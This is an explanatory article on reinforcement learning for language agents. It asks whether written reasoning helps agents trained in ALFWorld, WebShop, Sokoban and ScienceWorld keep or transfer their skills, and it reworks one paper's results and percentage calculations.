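# Reasoning, specialisation and transfer in language agents trained by reinforcement learning

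## Language agents, reinforcement learning and written reasoning

A language agent is a large language model that carries out a task over many steps by reading and writing text. A program called the environment describes the current situation to the model. The model writes an action, and the program carries it out and returns a new description. The environment can be a simulated kitchen, an online shop or a grid puzzle. Developers commonly ask the model to write out its reasoning before each action, but the environment responds only to the action.

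Reinforcement learning is one way to improve such an agent. The model attempts tasks many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the text of the better attempts more probable. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that environments that can score attempts in bulk are expensive to build. Developers therefore train agents in a few environments and then use those agents in many other settings. Most of the direct evidence on whether written reasoning helps an agent work in settings it wasn't trained in comes from text environments and models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by present standards.

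### One turn of an agent

Liu and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In the observation, the agent is in the middle of a room with objects including numbered cabinets, five drawers, two countertops, a fridge and a microwave. The task is to "find two knife and put them in drawer". The example then lists the actions currently open to the agent, nearly all of which are "go to" followed by a place.

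The agent then writes its reasoning, which the simulator never reads. The agent notes that the task calls for two knives, that their location is unknown and that knives are usually kept near the kitchen area, and it chooses drawer 5. The matching action on the list is "go to drawer 5". The reasoning is not very good because it confuses the drawer where the knives must end up with the place where they might be now.

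The simulator then returns a new observation built from templates. In *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), going to a place produces a list of the objects visible there, in the form "On table 1, you see a mug 1". A successful manipulation produces a confirmation such as "You put mug 1 on desk 2", and a failed one produces "Nothing happens". The agent reads the new text, reasons and acts again, and continues until it solves the task or runs out of turns.

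Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the reason-then-act format in *ReAct*. They added language to the set of actions that an environment permits, so that the model could also "act" by writing a thought. A thought doesn't affect the environment, but it is added to the text that the model reads before its next step. In their main experiments, they did no training and instead prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with a few worked examples that either included thoughts or had them removed. On 134 ALFWorld games in unfamiliar rooms, the best of six prompts with thoughts solved 71%, and the best without them solved 45%. On the shopping simulation WebShop, the success rates were 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. With smaller models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, the format gave the worst results of four prompting methods on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset.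 It became the best of the four only after the team finetuned the models on 3,000 successful attempts.

Later work disputes the explanation of these gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test task, and finds that neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts accounts for it. Both results concern prompting, where performance depends heavily on the examples. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so neither result shows what role reasoning plays there.

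### The policy with and without reasoning

Let *s* stand for the situation: the task, the current observation and whatever history the prompt includes. Let *z* be the written reasoning and *a* the action. The agent's policy, π, is the probability distribution from which the model draws its text. With reasoning on, the model makes two draws in order:

z ~ π(z | s), then a ~ π(a | s, z)

The probability of a particular pair of reasoning *z* and action *a* is the product π(z | s) · π(a | s, z). Summing this product over every possible *z* gives the probability of the action regardless of the reasoning.

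With reasoning off, one draw remains:

a ~ π(a | s)

Switching off written reasoning leaves the weights, the observation and the permitted actions unchanged, but it removes the intermediate text on which the action could depend. If choosing well takes several steps of inference, the network must complete them internally while it produces the few tokens (word fragments) that make up the action. The resulting distribution over actions may not equal the one obtained by summing over all possible reasoning texts, so switching reasoning off can change what the agent does even before any training.

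How much is lost with *z* also depends on what the prompt keeps from earlier turns. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines each action to include its reasoning trace and the situation to include all earlier actions, so a thought at turn 2 can still influence turn 9. The example prompts of Liu and colleagues list recent observations and actions without the reasoning that led to them, so a thought can affect later turns only through the action it produced.

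### Learning from the outcome

Outcome reward scores an attempt by how it ended. Liu and colleagues give 10 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, and subtract 0.1 for invalid actions. An attempt can last up to 50 turns, and a single score at the end does not show which of them led to the result.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, turns that number into a training signal by comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The older method, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect from each point in the text. GRPO does without it. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

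advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take eight attempts at the knife task, the group size that Liu and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both use, and let two succeed. Score a success 1 and a failure 0, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does in writing out the formula. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Then:

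- each of the two successful attempts has advantage (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73;
- each of the six failed attempts has advantage (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The eight advantages sum to zero. Scoring success at 10 instead of 1 doesn't change them, because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. (Software that divides by seven rather than eight when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.62 and −0.54.) Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. An initial policy that almost never solves a task therefore has little to learn from, so experimenters often have to prepare a small model before reinforcement learning can start.

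With outcome reward, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token in an attempt. Liu and colleagues do the same across turns, so all the actions in an attempt share one advantage. Suppose one of the two successful attempts took ten turns, with 80 tokens of reasoning and 6 tokens of action in each. All 860 tokens get +1.73, and 800 of them are reasoning. If the attempt succeeded, the muddled passage about drawer 5 gets the same positive advantage as the decision that found the knives. A sensible passage in one of the six failed attempts gets −0.58. Training can favour useful reasoning only over many groups, and only if that reasoning occurs more often in attempts that succeed.

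Tokens with the same advantage can change in probability by different amounts, because the change also depends on how probable each token already was. GRPO clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the attempt was sampled, and a penalty (the KL term) keeps the model close to a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant called process supervision, in which another model scores each reasoning step, so tokens in one attempt can have different advantages. Liu and colleagues' agent experiments do not use a model to score individual steps.

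The logarithm of the two-draw policy shows what the reward can act on:

log π(z, a | s) = log π(z | s) + log π(a | s, z)

The same advantage multiplies both terms, so training with reasoning on can change how the agent reasons, how it acts on its reasoning, or both. With reasoning off, the only term is log π(a | s), and every improvement has to come from changing how the agent maps situations directly to actions.

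### Four environments

Liu and colleagues train and test in four text environments, and much of the later evidence concerns these or close relatives.

**WebShop** (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon. It includes 12,087 written instructions, such as a request for a particular kind of shoe under a certain price. The agent sees the text of a search page, a results page, a product page or a page of details, and can type a query or click a button. The original reward is the share of requirements for attributes, options and price that the purchase meets, scaled down if the product is the wrong type. Only a full score counts as success.

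**ALFWorld** has six kinds of household task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or examining an object under a lamp. The agent sees a list of furniture and must visit or open pieces to find out what they hold. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten commands: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look.

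**Sokoban** is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Liu and colleagues use a 6 × 6 grid with a single box. The agent receives the coordinates of the walls, the box, the target and itself, and may move up, down, left or right. The team chose coordinates because their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made no meaningful progress in training when they presented the grid as a matrix of symbols.

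**ScienceWorld**, which Liu and colleagues call SciWorld, has 30 tasks from elementary-school science, set in ten connected locations. In one task (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022, *ScienceWorld*), the agent must find a metal fork, wire it into a circuit with a light bulb, see whether the bulb lights, and put the fork in the box that matches the result. The agent sees a description of the room and its contents. It has 25 kinds of action, which combine with the objects present to give roughly 200,000 possible commands per step, most of them meaningless.

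Each of the four has a different interface, meaning the format of observations and permitted actions. An agent that has learned to write "go to drawer 5" cannot use that command in Sokoban. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are more alike, since both involve finding and handling objects in rooms, but their commands also differ.

### In-domain success, cross-domain success and the initial policy

In-domain success is the share of held-out tasks that an agent solves in the environment where it trained. Cross-domain success, which many papers call out-of-domain or OOD success, is the share it solves in environments that the reinforcement learning run did not use. For an agent trained in ALFWorld, the 134 ALFWorld games set in unseen rooms measure in-domain success, because the environment is the same. Liu and colleagues use the games this way, although Shridhar and colleagues, who introduced them, describe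 them as a test of out-of-distribution generalisation.

Both measures should use the initial policy as their baseline, meaning the model just before the run under study. This is often different from the model its developer released. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially solved almost nothing in WebShop, so Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of reinforcement learning there, which brought it to 34.4%, and started other runs from the resulting model. For a later run in ALFWorld, WebShop counts as cross-domain even though the model had already trained on it.

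Transfer is improvement over the initial policy in an environment that the training run did not use. Retention means that performance there does not fall below that of the initial policy. Specialisation is improvement in the training environment that does not carry over to other environments, whether or not performance in those others falls. The invented scores below show the percentage of tasks solved, with success in the training environment held fixed while the other scores vary.

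| | Household tasks (trained) | Shopping (untrained) | Puzzle (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| Agent A | 75 | 35 | 15 |
| Agent B | 75 | 45 | 22 |
| Agent C | 75 | 10 | 5 |

Agents A and C both specialised. In shopping and the puzzle, where neither was trained, A kept its existing ability but gained none, while C lost ability. Agent B's training did transfer. A scores 25 points higher than C in shopping and 10 points higher in the puzzle, but comparison with the first row shows that this is entirely because C got worse. Comparing only A and C could therefore wrongly suggest that A had learned something general about solving tasks.

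Training in one environment can raise an agent's score in some environments and lower it in others, and an average can hide this. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 3 billion parameters, in a grid world named BabyAI, with reasoning on. Its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, so the training transferred there. Its score on SearchQA, a search and question-answering environment, barely changed, going from 23.7 to 22.6, and its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. The mean change over the four untrained environments was a gain of 1.4 points, which hides both the large gain on WebShop and the large loss on ALFWorld. When the team repeated the run with the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, the WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. A claim about transfer therefore means little unless it names the model, the training environment and the test environment.

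### The question

When Liu and colleagues switched reasoning off in their runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in-domain success stayed the same or rose in some runs, but cross-domain success fell in most. The in-domain result is unsurprising if the agent can learn which action works in each situation and sample it directly from π(a | s), since the reasoning text then adds little but length. It is less clear why the same agent, with the same weights, would need that text in a new environment.

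The agent without reasoning may have learned brittle heuristics, rules that earn reward only because of some regularity in the training environment. Alternatively, the agent with reasoning may have learned transferable skills, such as refining a search that failed. A third possibility is that training without reasoning overwrites more of what the initial policy could already do. Only transferable skills would give a reason to expect scores above the initial policy's, as with Agent B. The other two explanations could at most account for why one agent ends up like A and another like C.

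## What happens when reasoning is switched off

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know which training environments do the least damage to an agent's abilities elsewhere. In a smaller experiment, they compared training with reasoning on and off, using the same model, environments and training settings. They had some reason to doubt that an agent needs to reason in text at all, because DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games at a human level, maps the screen image directly to a move.

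### Two initial policies

A loss of ability can only show up in an environment where the model had some success to begin with. The 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct some initial success in shopping and produced the initial policy, Ckpt V1 (V1 from here on). V1 solved only 3.1% of ScienceWorld tasks, and its success rate there stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning in ScienceWorld.

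The team therefore made a second initial policy, V2, by supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate example text. About 83% of the data was expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld. The rest was V1's attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop, including failed ones. For every 19 pairs of a situation and an action from ScienceWorld, there were 3 from ALFWorld, 1 from WebShop and none from Sokoban. The team stopped training after 100 steps, which gave the best balance between ScienceWorld and the other three environments. V2 solved 18.0% of ScienceWorld tasks.

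The two policies were trained differently, which affects how to interpret the results. V1 had only brief trial-and-error training on shopping, while V2 had also been trained to imitate examples from three of the four environments.

### Seven training runs, each with reasoning on and off

Each run consisted of 150 steps of GRPO in a single environment. The team started three runs from V1 (in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban) and four from V2 (in the same three and ScienceWorld). At every step the agent made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 19,200 attempts per run. An attempt could last up to 50 turns in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and up to 15 in WebShop and Sokoban. The learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty were the same in all runs.

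The team then tested each agent in the environment where it had trained and in the others. They saved a checkpoint every 15 steps and averaged the success rates of the last four, from step 105 to step 150, which reduces the effect of any one lucky checkpoint. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds, so each score in the tables below is based on twelve evaluations. However, the paper's main results table has no standard deviations, so small differences are hard to interpret.

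With reasoning off, the agent wrote no reasoning during training or during testing, so a difference in score could come from either.

### Losses with reasoning on

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with reasoning on, with in-domain scores in italics. The paper reports gains over the initial policy, which are added here to the initial score.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
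|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V1 before the run** | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| V1 trained in ALFWorld | *73.0* | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| V1 trained in WebShop | 10.8 | *58.0* | 12.8 | – |
| V1 trained in Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | *48.5* | – |
| **V2 before the run** | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| V2 trained in ALFWorld | *82.5* | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| V2 trained in WebShop | 17.0 | *67.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
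| V2 trained in Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | *49.8* | 13.0 |
| V2 trained in ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | *38.2* |

All seven agents improved a great deal in their training environment. In the untrained environments, 16 of the 18 scores fell below the initial policy's. The two exceptions were Sokoban scores of agents that started from V1, which rose by 1.5 and 0.3 points. Across the untrained environments, the V1 agents lost an average of 9.5 points and the V2 agents lost a little over 4 points.

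There is therefore almost no transfer here that reasoning could explain. An agent with reasoning on can still do better than its counterpart without reasoning, but nearly always because its performance drops less.

The size of the loss also depended on the training environment. Liu and colleagues ranked the agents in each untrained environment and added up the ranks. Among the V2 agents, the one trained in ScienceWorld came first, followed by those trained in Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. The team links this order to the amount of text in each observation and the length of the tasks. Observations average about 1,570 characters in ALFWorld, against 2,850 to 3,110 in the other three. Tasks take about 34 turns in WebShop, against 42 to 44 elsewhere, counting a failure as 50 turns. ScienceWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both measures. With only four environments, many other properties could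 produce the same order, and the team calls this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

### In-domain results with reasoning off

Switching reasoning off raised in-domain success in three of the seven runs. The agent trained in ALFWorld from V1 reached 77.0% without reasoning and 73.0% with it. Success also rose in the V1 run in WebShop and the V2 run in Sokoban. In the other four runs, the agent did better with reasoning on.

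The paper's summaries of this result differ slightly. The abstract describes reasoning as "not always improving" in-domain performance, which fits the scores. The introduction and conclusion claim that reasoning doesn't improve in-domain scores, although scores were higher with reasoning in four of the seven runs.

There is no clear pattern in which runs benefited from switching reasoning off. In ALFWorld and WebShop, runs with reasoning off did better than those with it on when they started from V1, and worse when they started from V2. In Sokoban, the reverse was true. If some environments just didn't need written reasoning, the effect should have had the same direction from both initial policies. The outcome may depend on what the model had learned before the run, or some of these differences may be due to chance. The four-point advantage in ALFWorld, for example, corresponds to about five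 of the 134 test games.

The results support the claim that an agent can learn these environments well without written reasoning. The V1 agent trained in ALFWorld tripled its initial success rate while writing only actions.

### Cross-domain results with reasoning off

The same agent did very badly in the shop.

| V1 trained in ALFWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
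| After, reasoning on | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| After, reasoning off | 77.0 | 0.8 | 7.5 |

The WebShop test has 500 shopping instructions and uses a reduced catalogue of 1,000 products. Before training in ALFWorld, V1 completed the equivalent of 172 instructions. After training, the agent with reasoning on completed 76 and the agent with reasoning off completed 4. V1 therefore lost more than half of its shopping ability even with reasoning on, and that drop of 96 instructions is larger than the difference of 72 between the two trained agents.

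A success rate near zero doesn't show whether the agent bought the wrong products or wrote commands that the shop could not carry out, and these failures would have different explanations. In ALFWorld the agent can copy every action from a list in the prompt, but in WebShop it also has to write search queries. An agent that had practised only copying might struggle to write them even if it understood the instruction well.

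The other runs mostly show the same pattern. Excluding the ScienceWorld score of the V2 agent trained in ALFWorld, agents scored lower with reasoning off in 13 of the 17 cross-domain comparisons and higher in the other four. These comparisons are not independent, because they come from only seven pairs of training conditions and an agent that has deteriorated generally will score badly in several environments at once.

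Switching reasoning off improved performance in three of the five Sokoban comparisons but reduced it in 11 of the 12 comparisons elsewhere. One reason may be that performance in Sokoban had little room to fall, since both initial policies solved only about one puzzle in eight.

The reasoning in Sokoban may also have been too poor to help. In the paper's example, the player has walls to the left, right and below and the box directly above, so the only possible move is up. The model's reasoning gives the box's position correctly but concludes that the player should move right, into a wall. The puzzle is easy, with a five-move solution (up, right, up, left, left). Leaving out reasoning this poor would not hurt an agent's performance, but a single example does not show how often such errors occurred.

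### Errors in the printed percentages

Liu and colleagues report success rates and an "OOD Change" column, which is meant to summarise how much cross-domain success changes when reasoning is off. Several of the falls in this column exceed 200%, but a success rate cannot fall by more than 100%, since a 100% fall takes it to zero.

The paper defines OOD Change in its account of a different experiment, in which the team added distracting text to observations. Applied to reasoning, the definition is:

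change = (total with reasoning off − total with reasoning on) / total with reasoning on

Each total is the sum of an agent's success rates in the environments it was not trained in. For the V1 agent trained in ALFWorld, the total is 15.2 + 14.0 = 29.2 with reasoning on and 0.8 + 7.5 = 8.3 with reasoning off. The change is (8.3 − 29.2) / 29.2, a fall of 71.6%, but the paper gives 119.0%.

The printed figure seems to come from a different denominator:

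(total with reasoning off − total with reasoning on) / (initial total − total with reasoning on)

The initial total for this agent is 34.4 + 12.5 = 46.9, so the result is −20.9 / 17.7, or about −118%. That matches the printed figure, allowing for rounding in the published scores. The same calculation reproduces six of the seven printed values. The seventh, a fall of 234.2% for the V2 agent trained in ALFWorld, fits neither formula.

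The distractor experiment has a similar problem. The three values for V1 match the second formula, and the three for V2 match the definition in the paper. The team is therefore more likely to have mixed up two calculations than to have reported the wrong success rates.

| Run | Initial total | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Printed fall | Fall by the paper's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
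| V1 trained in ALFWorld | 46.9 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 119.0% | 71.6% |
| V2 trained in Sokoban | 78.2 | 67.0 | 42.8 | 216.5% | 36.1% |
| V2 trained in ScienceWorld | 74.3 | 67.6 | 52.7 | 216.9% | 22.0% |

The second formula divides the extra loss from switching reasoning off by the loss that training caused even with reasoning on. For the V2 agent trained in Sokoban, the ratio was a little over two. But the ratio becomes very large when the loss with reasoning on is small, because that loss is the denominator. This happened in ScienceWorld, where the total fell by only 6.7 points with reasoning on.

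The correction reverses the order of these three runs. According to the printed column, switching reasoning off did the most harm after training in ScienceWorld and the least after training in ALFWorld. By the paper's own definition, the ALFWorld agent lost almost three quarters of the cross-domain success it had with reasoning on, while the ScienceWorld agent lost just over a fifth. Different initial policies may explain part of this gap, since the ALFWorld run started from V1 and the other two from V2.

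The paper also reports the reasoning-on scores inconsistently. The tables used here give the WebShop success of the agents trained in ALFWorld as 15.2 (from V1) and 30.5 (from V2), but a table on the effects of supervised finetuning gives 10.8 and 17.8. The lower numbers look like a copying error, because they match two scores for the opposite direction, from V1 agents trained in WebShop and tested in ALFWorld without and with added distractors. If 10.8 were the right figure for V1, the advantage of keeping reasoning on in WebShop would shrink from 14.4 points to 10.

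Liu and colleagues repeat the claim that reasoning plays a "crucial role in preserving generalization" in the paper's listing at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The listing contains only the abstract and no corrected figures, so it does not settle any of this.

### The authors' explanation

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning is "essential for transferring or preserving agentic capabilities" in environments that an agent did not train in. Their results support the claim about preserving capabilities much better than the claim about transferring them, because agents with reasoning on kept more of the initial policy's abilities but hardly ever exceeded them.

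The word "essential" is also too strong for some of the runs. The V2 agent trained in ScienceWorld kept 52.7 of its initial 74.3 points across the three environments it wasn't trained in when reasoning was off. That is clearly worse than the 67.6 points it kept with reasoning on, but the agent still retained most of its ability.

In the paper's discussion of training environments, the team suggests that long, difficult tasks exercise "decomposition, progression, and potentially correction over a long horizon". Reasoning might help if writing it out gives an agent practice in these procedures, which could be the skills that transfer to other environments.

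The experiment does not test this account directly. It measures how often agents succeed, but not whether their reasoning contains such procedures or whether the procedures affect their actions. It also does not compare useful reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length. Greater forgetting with reasoning off could produce much the same success rates.

### Evidence from other models

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no direct replication, which would train one group of agents with reasoning and another without it, starting from the same initial policy, and test both in environments they had not trained in. The result therefore rests on one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 and two initial policies derived from it. Several studies from 2026 cover parts of the question.

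The Qwen2.5 agents of Xi and colleagues all trained with reasoning on, and they improved on average in unseen environments, by 3.32 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.44 for the 7-billion one. Training with reasoning on therefore does not always lead to cross-domain loss, although the Llama agents got worse in almost every case. The studies differ in model family, environments and how much earlier reasoning the agent can reread, and any of these might explain the different results. It is unknown whether the Qwen models would lose their average gain if reasoning were switched off.

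In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents trained with reasoning on. At successive checkpoints, they compared the action an agent chose after reasoning with the action it chose straight from the prompt. The direct actions became substantially better during training, while the advantage of reasoning first stayed about the same. Later checkpoints were also less likely to change their action in response to the reasoning. Even agents that practise with reasoning therefore improve at choosing actions directly, which helps explain why reasoning can be unnecessary in-domain. But because all these agents trained with reasoning, the comparison cannot show what an agent loses by training without it.

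Other work removes only part of the reasoning. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes RACE, a method that trains agents to skip reasoning on turns where they don't need it. After supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-9B gained 54.76 points in ScienceWorld and 37.80 in WebShop over the untrained model, while using 36.5% and 80.3% fewer reasoning tokens. The reinforcement learning stage alone added 30.23 and 8.00 points and shortened the reasoning further. A newer and slightly larger model can thus improve greatly while reasoning less, which agrees with the in-domain half of the Llama result. However, RACE agents can still reason on turns that seem to need it, which the Llama agents with reasoning off could never do. Being able to reason may help a lot in some environments. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), thinking before each action raised an OLMo3 agent's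 success in ALFWorld from 4.5% to 33.6%, without any training in ALFWorld.

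## Separating reasoning in training from reasoning at test time

Liu and colleagues switched reasoning off during both training and testing, so these agents' low scores in new environments could come from training without reasoning, being tested without it, or both.

"Disabling reasoning" can mean switching it off only during training, only at test time, or during both. The training mode affects the agent's final weights, but the test mode does not.

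Teams have practical reasons to remove reasoning from both training and testing. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) describes agents that train and test in ALFWorld and WebShop without any reasoning. It argues that rewarding a successful attempt also rewards any mistaken thoughts in it, and that actions such as picking up an object often need little deliberation. Leaving reasoning out also cut training time from about seven days to two. Developers who want a fast agent will also run it without reasoning, so they have little reason to test it with reasoning on.

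### Six scores

Separating the two effects requires six scores for each pair of training and test environments: one for each of the four combinations of training mode and test mode, and one for the initial policy in each test mode. The table shows those that Liu and colleagues report for V2 when the agent is trained in ALFWorld and tested in WebShop.

| WebShop success (%) | Reasoning on at test | Reasoning off at test |
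|---|---|---|
| Initial policy (V2) | 38.3 | unknown |
| Trained in ALFWorld with reasoning on | 30.5 | unknown |
| Trained in ALFWorld with reasoning off | unknown | 1.0 |

The rows of the table differ in the model's weights, and the columns differ in whether the model reasons at test time. The two scores in the published comparison, 30.5 and 1.0, differ in both.

Suppose the agent trained without reasoning scored 30 in WebShop when allowed to reason at test time. Its ability to shop would have survived the training, and its score of 1.0 would mean only that it could not use that ability without reasoning. If it still scored 1, the training itself would have done the damage. If the agent trained with reasoning also fell to about 1 when prevented from reasoning at test time, training without reasoning would have done no additional harm.

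In these mixed cells, the agent is tested in a mode it never practised and may fail to follow the format. For example, after 150 steps of writing bare commands, it may ignore an instruction to reason first. Experimenters would have to check that it actually writes reasoning before interpreting its score.

The same three scores are missing for all seven of Liu and colleagues' pairs of runs. Filling them in would require no further training, only testing each of the 14 trained agents in the other mode and the two initial policies with reasoning off. As of early October 2026, no published study appears to fill all six cells for language agents trained by reinforcement learning.

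### The change that training causes

Each trained agent's baseline has to be the initial policy in the same test mode. Let S(training mode, test mode) be a trained agent's success rate, and let S(initial, test mode) be the initial policy's. The quantity wanted is the change that training causes with reasoning off, minus the change that it causes with reasoning on:

D = [S(off, off) − S(initial, off)] − [S(on, on) − S(initial, on)]

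A negative D means that the run without reasoning did more harm, or less good, than the run with it. D is a difference in differences, a measure economists use to compare groups that started at different levels.

For V2, ALFWorld and WebShop, three of the four scores are known. If *b* is the missing one, V2's success in WebShop with reasoning off, then

D = (1.0 − b) − (30.5 − 38.3) = 8.8 − b

Liu and colleagues give no value for *b*. The two below are invented.

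| V2 without reasoning, before the run (*b*) | Change with reasoning off | Change with reasoning on | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +6.8 |
| 35 | −34.0 | −7.8 | −26.2 |

If V2 could complete only 2% of the shopping tasks without reasoning, it had almost no shopping ability in that mode for ALFWorld training to remove. The 29.5-point gap between the two trained agents would then be smaller than the 36.3-point gap that already existed between V2's two modes. If V2 could complete 35% without reasoning, training without reasoning removed nearly all of its shopping ability, while training with reasoning removed about a fifth.

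Percentage points are a poor measure so close to zero, because an agent that starts at 2 cannot lose more than 2. Proportionally, a drop from 2 to 1 is a loss of 50%, compared with 20% with reasoning on, and training without reasoning is worse for any *b* above about 1.3. With a low baseline, the harm from training without reasoning would hardly show up in WebShop scores, just as losses could not show up in ScienceWorld scores in V1, so a low baseline would not prove that such training is harmless.

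### How the initial policies learned to shop

The baseline may be low. V1 got its shopping ability from 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and those steps probably used reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't say so outright, but every example prompt they print, including the one for WebShop, includes an instruction to reason before acting.

It is less clear whether the warm-up data used to train V2 included reasoning. V1 presumably generated its share from the same prompts, and therefore with reasoning, but the paper does not mention whether the expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld included any.

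If the model learned to shop while reasoning, switching reasoning off also removes the format in which it learned the skill. Training reinforced reading a page, writing a passage about it and then clicking. With reasoning off, the model has to click at the point where it had learned to start writing. It could fail there even if it can plan well, for instance by writing a sentence instead of an action the shop can carry out.

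Other runs in the same study suggest that *b* was not close to zero for V2. After training in ScienceWorld without reasoning, the V2 agent solved 32.5% of WebShop tasks without reasoning. After training in Sokoban, it solved 25.8%. Neither environment involves shopping. If training in them could only lower the WebShop score, *b* must have been at least 32.5, which puts D for the ALFWorld run at −23.7 or lower. Training without reasoning would then have caused most of the drop.

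The same argument is less conclusive for V1. Its agent trained in Sokoban without reasoning solved 17.2% of WebShop tasks, so V1 would have started at 17.2% or higher. For V1 trained in ALFWorld, D is 20.0 − b, which is negative only if b, V1's starting score, was above 20. V1's score fell to 0.8%, close to V2's 1.0%, but the training mode may account for a smaller share of V1's fall.

The assumption behind both estimates may not hold. The 150 training steps in ScienceWorld could have taught V2 to answer any prompt with a bare command, which would raise its WebShop score when tested without reasoning even if it learned nothing about shopping. Experiments on mathematics show that gains of this kind can be large.

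### Training without reasoning, testing with it

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to train models with their usual reasoning switched off, then tested them with it on and off. The training used single questions, which the model answers once, with no environment to act in.

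Their main model was Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters. It normally writes long reasoning inside a marked block and then gives a short answer. The team ended each prompt with an empty, closed block, so the model started at the answer. They trained it on about 53,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and rewarded correct final answers.

The table shows accuracy averaged over three competition mathematics tests and one test of science questions (GPQA). For the runs with reasoning on, the averages are calculated from the paper's scores for each test.

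| Qwen3-4B, mean accuracy (%) | Reasoning on at test | Reasoning off at test |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 60.5 | 25.8 |
| Trained with reasoning on, 20 steps | 60.7 | unknown |
| Trained with reasoning on, 216 steps | 63.2 | unknown |
| Trained with reasoning off, 220 steps | 63.9 | 60.0 |

Before any of this training, switching reasoning off lowered the model's score by 34.7 points, more than the gap between Liu and colleagues' two V2 agents in WebShop. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a policy starts from the same level with and without reasoning.

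The baseline also changes the conclusion. In a comparison like the one in the agent study, training without reasoning would appear slightly worse, with a score of 60.0 (reasoning off throughout) against 63.2 (reasoning on throughout). But the model trained with reasoning gained 2.7 points over its starting level, while the model trained without it gained 34.2, so D is +31.5. Much of that difference arises because the initial policy did so badly without reasoning that it had far more room to improve.

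Training without reasoning did not damage the model's ability to reason either. With reasoning back on at test time, accuracy was 3.4 points above the initial policy's. Accuracy also rose outside mathematics, from 54.9% to 57.0% on a programming test and from 64.9% to 70.2% on a test of following instructions. After 216 steps of training with reasoning on, the scores on these two tests were 54.3% and 65.1%. One would expect the opposite pattern if training without reasoning always led to specialisation, although a new subject is a milder change than a new interface.

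Xu and colleagues present their method as better than ordinary training at equal compute. Long reasoning takes so much compute to generate that the same amount covered 20 training steps with reasoning on and 220 with it off. At roughly equal numbers of steps, training took about 15,700 GPU hours with reasoning on and 1,800 with it off, but the resulting models had nearly the same accuracy when tested with reasoning on (63.2% and 63.9%). The experiment supports the claim that training with reasoning off did no harm, but not that it taught the model more per step.

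Length limits can also distort such comparisons. The team capped answers in the run without reasoning at 4,000 tokens, then 8,000, then 16,000. When it applied the same caps to a run with reasoning, average accuracy over six tests fell from 60.3% to 52.9%. The short caps hurt only the mode that needed longer answers, so a fair comparison of training modes needs limits that suit both.

The biggest obstacle to applying these results to agents is that the model kept reasoning in its answers. The prompt still asked it to reason step by step, and by the end of training its answers without the thinking block averaged 9,900 tokens, up from 4,800. For a smaller model, DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the team counted how often steps contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". During training without the thinking block, the rate fell at first and then climbed, and it followed a similar course inside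 the block when the team tested with reasoning on. The model had practised checking its work in its answers and then did so in the thinking block too. An ALFWorld agent that may write only actions such as "go to drawer 5" cannot practise this in its output.

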